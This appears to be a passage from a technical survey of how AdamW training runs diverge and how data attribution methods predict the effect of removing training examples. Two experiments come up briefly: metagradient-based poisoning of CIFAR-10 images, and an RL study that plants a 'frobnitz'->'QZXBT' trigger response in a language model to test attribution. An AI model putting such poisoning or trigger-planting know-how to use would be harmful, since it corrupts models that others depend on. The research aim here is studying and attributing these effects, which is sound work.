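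A later test in the same paper compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with almost equal learning rates and similar losses. In ten such pairs, the checkpoint with the higher score had a median drift only 0.003 larger, and slightly fewer of its first choices changed. The score may still be related to how quickly runs separate at first, but it adds little information once the learning rate and stage of training are known.

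Liu and colleagues used the score to decide when to damp AdamW. They then lowered the learning rate, shrank $m$, slowed the changes in $v$, enlarged the divisor and limited the length of each step. With this damping, the same perturbation at step 2,000 changed 0.83% of first choices instead of 35.7%, and 88.3% of generated texts were identical.

The damping also raised validation loss from 3.92 to 4.03, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%. That is a large increase in loss for most developers. Stronger damping reduced the average drift further but raised the loss to 4.14.

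The timing also mattered less than the damping. When Liu and colleagues applied the same amount of damping at the checkpoints with the largest gradients, only 0.76% of first choices changed, and the loss was almost the same. But timing the damping by the score preserved more of the generated texts, by 7.8 percentage points.

None of these runs used SGD. Two variants of AdamW, including SPAM, were about as sensitive as AdamW, with 35% to 39% of first choices changed. The study therefore shows that AdamW runs can drift apart while their losses stay close, but it does not show that adaptive step sizes are the reason.

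### A larger model and different batches

The effect was far smaller when Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-1B with AdamW. On average, 2.3% of first choices differed after 1,000 steps, and the difference in loss was about 0.0002. Between 0.5% and 1.3% of answers changed, depending on the benchmark, and about 64% of generated texts were identical.

Factors other than model size could also explain the difference. The OLMo-1B experiment used a peak learning rate 40 times lower than the small model's, as well as a different $\beta_2$ and different data. OLMo-1B had already been through a long pre-training run. These results therefore don't establish that larger models are generally more stable, or that every language model would change by 35.7%.

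Liu and colleagues also trained the same model with Muon on most of the weight matrices and AdamW on the remaining weights. After 200 steps, altering the weights or Muon's momentum had changed 1.1% to 1.6% of first choices. Muon has no second moment, so this kind of sensitivity doesn't require dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ throughout the network.

Feeding the two runs different batches had a much larger effect than a single change to the weights or optimiser state. From step 1,000 of the Muon experiment, 8.7% of first choices differed with different batches, compared with at most 1.9% after any single change. With different batches, the figure was 13.3% from step 250 and 3.0% from step 2,000.

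A change to the state is made only once, and the shared batches that follow push both runs in similar directions, whereas different batches add a new difference at every step. When the batches differed, the two runs' updates were about 1.39 apart on the relative scale, close to the 1.41 for unrelated updates.

Removing an example and moving the later ones up would also add a new difference at every step from then on, which is a strong reason to keep the later examples in their original batches.

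### From altered weights to altered data

Most of these experiments add random noise to the weights, whereas a training example affects the weights through its gradient and, under Adam, changes both $m$ and $v$. Kwok and colleagues sometimes used the gradient of an extra batch as the noise, which is closer to a change in the data. Networks were more sensitive to this than to random noise of the same size, and the direction of the perturbation mattered more later in training. Random noise may therefore underestimate the effect of a change in the data.

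In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) changed the data directly. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch with AdamW for 9,536 steps. At step 200, just after warmup ended, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch and left everything else the same. The replacement text contained one of three passages: prose about a real person, similar prose about an invented person, or random characters. They ran each version with eight seeds, and each run had an unaltered twin with the same seed.

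For the two prose passages, the replacement changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length. If $\beta_1$ was 0.9, a tenth of the new gradient enters the next step, so the replacement changes that step by about $0.0006 \times 0.1 \times 0.022$, or 0.0000013, for a weight with a typical gradient. That is roughly $7\times10^{-5}$ of a weight of 0.02, a common size in a new GPT-2 model. By this rough estimate, Liu and colleagues' perturbation of $10^{-5}$ is not unrealistically large compared with the effect of replacing one text.

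The small initial difference grew considerably, as the measurements for the passage about the invented person show:

| Training step | Average distance between altered run and twin |
|---|---|
| 199 | 0 |
| 249 | 1.38 |
| 299 | 8.72 |
| 5,049 | 219.7 |
| 9,535 | 236.9 |

The growth was clearly not exponential here either. Between steps 249 and 299, the distance grew about sixfold. At that rate, it would have passed 500 in a little over 100 more steps, but it took more than 4,700 steps to reach about 220.

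Averaged over all three passages, the final distance was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The loss barrier was 0.15, about 3% of the 4.93 between seeds. Speck and Shepard conclude that the replacement moved the model within its basin. A stricter definition of a basin, which allows no barrier at all, would count the models as slightly separated.

Speck and Shepard regard the 44% figure for distance as a lower bound, because networks with different initial weights can arrange similar hidden units differently, which inflates the distance between seeds.

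How far the weights moved didn't depend on the content of the replacement. The distances for the two prose passages and for random characters were within 2% of each other at every measured step. The model briefly learned the prose. After 50 steps, its loss on a passage it had seen was about 0.04 lower than that of a model that had seen the other passage instead. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, although most of the growth in distance happened after step 50.

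The final distance is therefore a poor measure of what a model retains from an example. Speck and Shepard also compared the held-out loss of the models given the two prose passages and found a difference of only 0.0004. They didn't measure how many first choices or benchmark answers changed, and Liu and colleagues' results show that many can change even when the loss is almost the same. The experiment covers only one model size and one point in training.

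It also did not include SGD. Other retraining studies do not compare optimisers either. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) describes removing individual examples and retraining with SGD and momentum. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model. Each of 50 seeds has one full run and 50 runs with one example missing. This design keeps the later batches in place, but it is meant to test data attribution methods.

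A direct test would remove the same examples from Adam and SGD runs that start from the same weights, then measure the loss and count the changed answers. It would also have to tune the learning rate for each optimiser, since changing only Adam's learning rate reduced the barrier in Altıntaş and colleagues' four-layer network from 48 points to almost none.

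## Can the effect of removing training data be predicted without retraining?

The effect of removing training data can be predicted without retraining for some training runs, including some that use Adam. If the random choices in training stay fixed, the best current method can predict how removing 1% of the examples changes a model's losses, and its predictions have a rank correlation above 0.9 with the actual changes. For one language model fine-tuned with AdamW, the correlation was 0.995. Methods that use less compute are much less accurate, partly because many of them treat Adam's steps as steps of SGD. The accurate predictions have been for fairly small models and short runs, and predicting a single output takes several times as much compute as training the model once.

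### Using the curvature at the end of training

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. The method assumes that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At that point, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing an example $z$ upsets the balance, and the minimum moves by about

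$$\theta^*_{-z} - \theta^* \approx \frac1n\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*; z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. With a single weight, multiplying by $H^{-1}$ simply means dividing by the curvature. The predicted change in the loss on a test example is then

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}} \approx \frac1n\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*; z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*; z)$$

For example, if a model has a single weight $\theta$ and its loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, the best weight is the mean of the numbers. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. The gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so the formula gives a change of −9/10 = −0.9 when 14 is removed. The other nine numbers have a mean of 4, so the true change is −1. The two differ because removing an example also reduces the total curvature, which the formula doesn't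 account for.

The optimiser doesn't appear in these formulas, which is reasonable if the loss has a single minimum that any good optimiser would reach. But deep networks have many minima, and training often stops before reaching one.

The method fails on Wilson and colleagues' classification problem. SGD and Adam both fit every training example exactly, so every example's gradient is zero at the end of training, and the formula predicts that removing any one example changes nothing. But leaving out a negative example and retraining with Adam flips that example's predicted label.

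### Following the effect through training

Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of removing an example from the step where the example would have appeared to the end of training. It doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. Hara and colleagues derived a version for SGD in 2019.

If $z$ is missing from a batch of $B$ examples at step $s$, the weights miss a movement of $-\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_s; z)/B$. The resulting difference then changes by the factor $I-\eta H$ at each later step, as it did for any small difference under SGD. After $T$ steps, the predicted change in test loss is

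$$\Delta\ell_{\text{test}} \approx \nabla\ell(\theta_T; z_{\text{test}})^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right] \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_s; z)$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the curvature is 1 and the example contributes 0.5 to the batch gradient. Leaving the example out of that batch shifts the weight by 0.05 at first, and 20 steps later the shift has shrunk to about 0.006. If the test loss has a gradient of 2, it changes by about 0.012.

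The two methods agree when training settles at a minimum. If every batch contains all $n$ examples, and an example's gradient $g$ and the curvature $h$ stay constant, the effects of leaving it out of every step add up to

$$\frac{\eta g}{n}\left(1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{g}{nh}$$

which is what the influence function gives. Unrolling also works if training stops early, but it needs a record of the run, including the batches and learning rates. It also assumes that the missing example makes only a small difference, so that later gradients change in proportion to it.

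The first stage of the derivation doesn't hold for Adam. Under SGD, removing an example from a batch shifts the weights by a known amount, because the step is proportional to the gradient. Suppose two examples in the first batch contribute 0.3 and 0.1 to the gradient of one parameter. SGD moves the parameter by $0.4\eta$, with $0.3\eta$ from the first example and $0.1\eta$ from the second. Adam moves it by $\eta$ whether the batch contains both examples or only one. Removing one example therefore doesn't change Adam's step, but removing both reduces it to zero, so the step isn't a sum of separate contributions from each example.

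### Including Adam's moments

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, solve this by changing the gradient instead of the weights. Their method, AdamW-influence, slightly reduces an example's contribution to the batch gradient. It then follows the resulting changes in the weights and both moments to the end of training, using the same kind of joint map as Liu and Li. Once the bias correction has faded, leaving out a contribution $g_z$ first shifts a weight by about

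$$\delta\theta = \eta\, g_z\left[\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt v+\epsilon} - \frac{(1-\beta_2)\,m\,g}{\sqrt v\,(\sqrt v+\epsilon)^2}\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the whole batch. The first term is the movement that the example would have caused through $m$, and the second comes from the change in the divisor. On Adam's very first step, with the bias correction included, the two terms almost cancel, which matches the case of the two examples.

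Deng and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. A formula can fail to match the training procedure, for example by assuming SGD. It can also rely on approximations, such as treating every effect as proportional to the change that caused it. Finally, rounding and variations between hardware operations add a little error that even retraining can't avoid.

To test the method, they dropped one example from one update, reran the rest of training and measured the change in loss on held-out examples. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual changes at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison. All the models were trained with AdamW:

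| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

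AdamW-influence was better in every case, but the relative improvements can be misleading. The largest, 500%, was for the convolutional network at the higher learning rate, where neither method was very useful.

When the fully connected network was trained with SGD instead, the SGD formula did far better at a learning rate of 0.001, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.05. AdamW-influence achieved only 0.21 for AdamW at the same rate. SGD usually takes much shorter steps than Adam at the same learning rate, so this difference doesn't show that Adam is inherently harder to predict.

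### Why accuracy falls during longer runs

The number of remaining steps also matters. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of training examples, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. On MNIST, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly even at a learning rate of 0.001.

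Deng and colleagues estimate the new error that each step adds to weight $i$ as

$$|r_i| \sim \eta\left(\frac{\|\delta\theta\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}} + \frac{(H\delta\theta)_i^2}{\hat v_i}\right)$$

where $\delta\theta$ is the predicted difference in the weights so far. If that difference doubles, the new error quadruples. The second term is specific to optimisers like Adam and is largest for weights with a small second moment. Adding up these errors over the run gives a warning of which predictions are unreliable, without any retraining. For the two MNIST networks, the warnings had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors in the predicted weights.

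Some of the highest correlations come from runs that hardly changed the model. The MNIST networks trained for 78 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 no weight could move by much more than 0.001. The Llama runs lasted 64 steps but had a warmup of 100 steps, so the learning rate never reached the values in the table.

Short-range predictions are still useful for choosing data during training. Deng and colleagues scored each candidate example by its predicted effect on validation loss a few steps later, and trained only on the best ones. For the fully connected network, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps at 0.0001. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidates, the AdamW scores gave a lower test loss than the SGD scores. The short-range AdamW scores also did better than AdamW scores calculated over a complete earlier run.

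### Estimates that stop after one step

LESS, a method Xia and colleagues published in 2024, was an earlier attempt to account for Adam when selecting fine-tuning data. It adapts a one-step estimate of influence to Adam's scaled updates but doesn't follow the effect through later steps.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, make a similar simplification for a different measure. An example's Shapley value is the average amount that it adds to a model's performance, taken over all possible subsets of the other examples. Calculating it exactly would require an enormous number of training runs. The in-run version considers each update separately and adds up the results. For Adam, the score at one step is approximately

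$$\phi_t(z) \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z_{\text{test}})^\top\, \frac{m_t(z)}{\sqrt{v_t(z)}+\epsilon}$$

where $m_t(z)$ and $v_t(z)$ are the moments after adding the example's gradient to a fixed history.

These scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam updates. Predicting the effect of one update is much easier than predicting the effect of retraining, since Liu and Li's experiments showed that much of a batch's effect can appear later, through the moments. The advantage over SGD-based scores is also unclear, because Ding and colleagues report the SGD-based correlation as 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different parts of their paper.

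They also estimated Shapley values by retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. This is plausible, but noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two sets of estimates for the same optimiser would agree.

The method's main attraction is its efficiency. GPT-2 trained at 95% of its normal speed while the scores were calculated, with almost no extra memory. The scores also helped to remove unhelpful data. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recognise sentiment, removing the 10% of examples with the lowest scores gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for removing 10% at random.

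### Differentiating through a whole training run

Training is a long series of differentiable operations, so a computer can in principle apply the chain rule to all of them. If each training example has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 when the example is included as usual and 0 when it is removed, then any measured output of the finished model, such as its loss on one question, is a function $f(w)$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $w$ is called a metagradient, and it gives the effect of slightly changing each example's weight. The calculation uses Adam's actual update rule, including both moments, so it requires no special derivation for Adam.

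The difficulty is memory. The calculation runs backwards from the last training step to the first, so it needs the intermediate results in reverse order, and storing them all would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the run. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments, then keeps splitting each segment in the same way. For a run of $T$ steps, it stores roughly $k\log_k T$ states and repeats the training about $1+\log_k T$ times. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, that is about 30 states and four runs, plus the backward calculation.

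An exact derivative can still fail to predict the effect of removing an example. In Wilson and colleagues' problem, reducing the weight of one negative example from 1 to 0.01 leaves the final model exactly the same when training uses full-batch Adam with $\epsilon=0$. The gradients of the example's private features become a hundred times smaller, but Adam still takes full-sized steps. The private features stop moving only when the weight reaches zero, and the example's total then jumps from −1 to 0.25. The derivative at a weight of 1 is zero, so it predicts that removal has no effect.

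Predictions therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data change the derivative only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues call this metasmoothness. To measure it, they train three times, with the data shifted by 0, $h$ and $2h$ in a random direction. If the final values of parameter $j$ are $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$, their score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j |c_j-a_j|\;\text{sign}(b_j-a_j)\;\text{sign}(c_j-b_j)}{\sum_j |c_j-a_j|}$$

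The score is 1 if every parameter moves in the same direction both times, and lower if many of them reverse.

Standard ways of training ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 weren't metasmooth. Widening the network, scaling down its final output and moving its normalisation layers before the nonlinear steps made training more metasmooth. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

Engstrom and colleagues then used metagradients to alter a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images to harm the network as much as possible. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had only lowered it to 91%. So in a smooth training run, the derivative can identify changes to the data that have large effects.

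### MAGIC and its cost

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use the metagradient to predict what happens when a set $R$ of examples is removed:

$$f(\text{without } R) - f(\text{all data}) \approx -\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

One metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any set of training data, but only on one output. The method was tested by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with all random choices fixed, and comparing the losses on individual test examples.

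With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions with Adam and LoRA. The predictions for GPT-2, also fine-tuned with Adam, were nearly perfect. They were accurate in size as well as rank, though less so as the share of data removed rose towards 20%. Two earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached a correlation of only about 0.25 for ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B.

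Ilyas and Engstrom made Adam smoother by adding a small constant to $v$ inside the square root. Normally, if a parameter's first gradient is close to zero, Adam's step reverses abruptly when the gradient changes sign, because the step's slope with respect to the gradient is about $\eta/\epsilon$, or $10^8\eta$ at the default $\epsilon$. The constant they used for Gemma-2B, $10^{-6}$, reduces the slope to about $1{,}000\eta$.

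Each output needs its own backward calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for one output, but their running time hardly increases with more outputs.

A developer who wants to know the effect of removing one particular book would do better to retrain once, which takes less computation and gives exact results for every output. MAGIC is useful for comparing many possible removals, such as finding which of 50,000 training images most affected one prediction.

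Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost of studying many outputs. A single backward calculation, or replay, can measure the effect of the data on a weighted sum of outputs as easily as on one of them. Their method SPELL chooses a limited number of such sums and uses them to estimate the effect on each output. The table gives average rank correlations for 500 outputs:

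| Method | Data removed | ResNet-9, SGD with momentum | 92-million-parameter language model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 1% | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 5% | 0.778 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, 100 replays | 1% | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| SPELL, 50 replays | 1% | 0.335 | 0.393 |

SPELL therefore achieves about half the correlation with a fifth of the replays. It reduces computation by less than a factor of five, because it pairs each replay with an additional forward calculation through training.

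A second method, MAGE, works better than SPELL for the outputs that the training data affect most. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 outputs and 500 replays, MAGE's correlation was 0.92 for the most affected quarter, as high as MAGIC's, but 0.35 for the least affected quarter. SPELL's correlations were 0.76 and 0.59. Chen and colleagues found that the size of an output's gradient in the finished model predicts almost perfectly how strongly the data affect it, so a developer can choose between the methods before running any replays.

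### Why can MAGIC be almost exact?

The main methods for Adam predict different things:

| | Data Shapley for Adam | AdamW-influence | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | One example missing from one update | One example missing from one update | Any set of examples missing from the whole run |
| Time of measurement | After that update | End of training | End of training |
| Effects on later steps | Ignored | Approximate derivative | Exact derivative |

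AdamW-influence and MAGIC both assume that small changes have proportional effects, so this assumption alone can't explain why their accuracy differs. MAGIC worked well for GPT-2 with a peak learning rate of 0.0008, eight times the highest rate at which Deng and colleagues tested the same model.

A more likely reason is that AdamW-influence only approximates the Hessian, using the gradients of individual examples. For the language models, it also tracks only random subsets of the parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom also chose smooth training procedures, whereas Deng and colleagues used standard ones. The two studies removed different amounts of data, so their correlations aren't directly comparable.

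MAGIC predicts the result of one training run, with the same initial weights and the remaining examples in their original batches. Earlier methods mostly predict the average over many seeds. Suppose that removing different subsets changes a loss with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that changing the seed adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.03. A perfect prediction of the average would then have a correlation of only about 0.32 with the results of single retrained models. Part of MAGIC's advantage over TRAK and EK-FAC therefore comes from predicting a single run instead of an average, and its accuracy may not carry over to a run with a new seed.

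Removing random examples is also a fairly easy test, because many of their effects cancel. If 500 examples each raise or lower a loss by 0.001 at random, the typical total change is about 0.022. If they all change it in the same direction, the total is 0.5, and an approximation that assumes small changes is more likely to fail. Removing every document on one subject could be closer to the second case, but neither Ilyas and Engstrom nor Chen and colleagues tested that kind of removal.

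Derivatives are also less reliable when training runs are long or unstable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, multiplying the initial noise by a thousand hardly increased the final distance between the weights, whereas a derivative would predict a thousandfold increase. In such a run, a derivative can describe the final difference in weights only for changes far smaller than the ones they tried.

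The run with a correlation of 0.995 was much gentler. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model for 256 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.000005, less than a hundredth of the peak rate in pre-training. A weight that moved by that step's learning rate at every step would have moved about 0.0007 in total. Their ResNet-9 was a harder test because it trained for 2,000 steps from random initial weights. Its correlation of 0.909 shows that longer runs can be predictable too. But it was trained using SGD with momentum, so comparing the two runs can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the run's length.

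If training isn't smooth enough, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting weights as the starting point. This fits the evidence that networks are most sensitive at the very start of training. But MAGIC then can't estimate the effect of the examples used in those first steps.

### What has been tested on language models?

The largest model in these removal tests is Gemma-2B, and Ilyas and Engstrom trained only the added LoRA matrices, not the original weights. Deng and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-1B in runs of only 64 steps, and their predictions were much less accurate. None of these tests covers language-model pre-training, which uses most of a model's training data. Chen and colleagues, for example, started every run from the same pre-trained checkpoint and removed only fine-tuning data.

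Choosing useful data is easier than predicting the exact effect of removing it, since the scores only need to separate helpful examples from harmful ones. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to select fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B. The resulting model was 42.5% accurate on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, compared with 41.8% for a model trained on data chosen by LESS and 41.2% for one trained on all the data. On a set of reasoning tasks, it reached 36.7%, while the other two both reached 35.2%.

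The removal tests also predict losses rather than whether the model's answer would change. MAGIC can in principle use any differentiable output, including the gap between the scores of the two highest-ranked tokens. If that gap is 0.02 and the predicted change is −0.05, the model's top-ranked token should switch. A developer would still need a separate replay for each position in the text, and a prediction error of just over 0.03 could make the forecast wrong.

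## Does a finding about one training run hold for the next run?

A finding about how one example affected one output may hold only for one training run. With a new seed, removing the same example may have no effect or the opposite effect. Average accuracy on data similar to the training data usually varies much less between seeds, and a group of documents that all teach the same behaviour can have a similar effect in every run. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and almost none separates Adam's contribution from other sources of randomness.

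### One run and the average run

Write $f(D, s)$ for some output of the model that results from training on data $D$ with seed $s$. In that run, removing the example $z$ has the effect

$$\Delta(s) = f(D \setminus z,\, s) - f(D, s)$$

MAGIC predicts $\Delta(s)$ for one known seed. Someone who wants to know why an existing model gave a particular answer needs this number. A developer deciding whether to leave $z$ out of the next model's training data needs the average of $\Delta(s)$ over seeds, because the next run will have a new seed.

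The average can be very expensive to measure. Suppose $f$ is the probability that a model gives to some answer. Removing $z$ raises it by 0.02 on average, while seeds scatter it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a developer trains $n$ models with $z$ and $n$ without it, all with independent seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$0.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This is 0.01 when $n$ is 200, so the developer needs 200 runs per condition for the shift to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, Sweeney's formula gives about 390 runs per condition. With one run per condition, the measured difference would have the right sign about 56% of the time.

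Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired outputs have a correlation of $r$, the requirement falls from 200 runs to $200(1-r)$ pairs, or 20 pairs when $r$ is 0.9. But paired runs can diverge widely after a small change, and the correlation may then be close to zero. In that case, $\Delta(s)$ has a standard deviation of 0.14 and is negative for about 44% of seeds, although its average is positive. A method could therefore correctly predict that removing $z$ lowers the output by 0.15 in this run and still mislead a developer about the next run.

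### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose to predict how removing a training example $z$ changes the distribution of outputs over seeds. Removal can change the average output or the spread. Suppose three models trained with $z$ give outputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three trained without it give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a method that compares only averages would assign $z$ no influence, even though training with $z$ makes the output vary much less between seeds.

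The Wasserstein distance captures both kinds of change. For a single output and equal numbers of models, it is the root mean square difference between the two sets of values, sorted from lowest to highest and paired in order. Here it is 0.16.

The choice of measure affects which training data appear most influential. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained small networks without random subsets of the data, then compared the 10% of subsets that most affected the average with the 10% that most affected the variance. The two groups shared only 8% of their members on one task and 11% on another, about what unrelated rankings would give.

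They also suggest why attribution methods did poorly in earlier leave-one-out tests. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, their predictions for single removed examples barely correlated with the outputs of individual retrained models. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. The seeds for the original and retrained models were independent, so this result doesn't depend on fixing the random choices, as MAGIC's does. The method had estimated the average effect well, but that effect was tiny compared with the variation between runs.

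The same paper gives a new justification for influence functions that doesn't assume the loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under SGD, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function at whichever local minimum the run reaches, apart from a possible component along directions where the loss is flat. A developer could therefore train models with many seeds, shift each one by its own influence function, and treat the results as approximate samples of models retrained without the example.

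The proof requires the learning rate to fall at a suitable rate, the run to settle at a minimum, and the removed example's gradient to have no component along the flat directions. On the concrete task, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and they agreed better at lower learning rates.

The theorem doesn't cover Adam, but a calculation with one weight suggests where the optimiser would matter. Leave out momentum, and suppose that Adam settles at a minimum with curvature $h$ while its divisor stays at $d$. If the removed example has gradient $g$, each step changes the predicted shift $r$ by

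$$\frac{\eta}{d}\left(\frac{g}{n} - h\,r\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples. The shift stops changing at $r = g/(nh)$, as it does under SGD, whatever the value of $d$. So Adam's scaling would affect how quickly the prediction reaches its limit, but not the limit itself. It could still affect which minimum the run reaches and how far the weights move along flat directions, and the influence function predicts neither.

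### Influence as a test between two distributions

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define influence by how easily an observer could tell whether a model's training data included certain examples. The observer sees a measurement such as the model's loss on one question. Let $\alpha$ be the share of false alarms, in which the observer wrongly concludes that the examples were missing, and $\beta$ the share of real removals that the observer fails to notice. If the measurement follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the size of the influence is

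$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In other words, $\mu$ is the average shift divided by the scatter between runs. In the worked example it is 0.2, and an observer who accepts 5% false alarms would notice only about 7% of removals. With a $\mu$ of 3, the observer would notice 91%.

When the distributions have other shapes, one number may not be enough to rank examples. Panda and colleagues imagine one harmful example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1%, and another whose removal raises it by 1% but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is better for someone who retrains once, but removing the second is better for someone who can retrain 20 times and keep the best model, because there is an 88% chance that at least one run will show the larger gain.

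They argue that this ambiguity disappears in long training runs, because the combined effect of many steps approaches the normal case. But their result for combining steps gives only an upper limit on the influence, so the effect on the finished model may be much smaller.

Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the first two examples of one class between runs and leaving the rest of the order unchanged. Influence functions and two other methods, TRAK and TracIn, gave one of the swapped examples a high score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. Panda and colleagues treat this instability as a defect. It is a defect for someone choosing data for future runs, but both scores could be correct for their own runs if the example had a larger effect when it came first.

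The f-INE algorithm avoids repeated retraining by measuring, at many points during training, how closely the gradient of a test question matches the gradients of batches with and without the examples of interest. Panda and colleagues tested it on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. More than 60% of these instructions ranked in the top fifth of the data by f-INE score, compared with 44% by LESS score. Relative to their averages, f-INE scores also varied 64% less than LESS scores across three seeds.

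Scores that vary less across seeds aren't necessarily more accurate, since a method could give every example the same score on every seed. f-INE also scores examples using a model trained on all the data, never one trained without the examples in question. Finding the biased instructions is better evidence that the scores are useful, but it doesn't show how much removing those instructions would change the next model.

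### A behaviour that appeared on every seed

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses, called rollouts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Nautiyal first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten examples of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a large bonus.

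All three seeds produced the behaviour, but its strength varied. On 20 test prompts, "QZXBT" appeared in 20, 8 and 14 of the responses. The small number of prompts alone cannot plausibly explain the gap between 20 and 8.

Nautiyal then checked which signals separated responses that contained the behaviour from those that didn't. One signal was how closely the direction of a response's gradient matched the gradient for producing the behaviour, and the other was simply the size of the gradient. The table gives the chance that a response with the behaviour scores higher than one without it, after a correction for how fluent the responses were. Guessing gives 0.5:

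| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Someone who had trained only with seed 0 would conclude that size is informative and direction is not. Seed 1 suggests the reverse.

The choice of responses, as well as training randomness, may contribute to this. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. The conclusion can therefore change even when the model stays the same. All these scores come from newly generated responses because the original ones were no longer available.

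### Do different seeds produce different behaviour?

Variation between runs might matter little if all the models were equally good. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that this is very nearly true of standard image classifiers. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

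Most of this variation comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs. Retraining many times and keeping the best network would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

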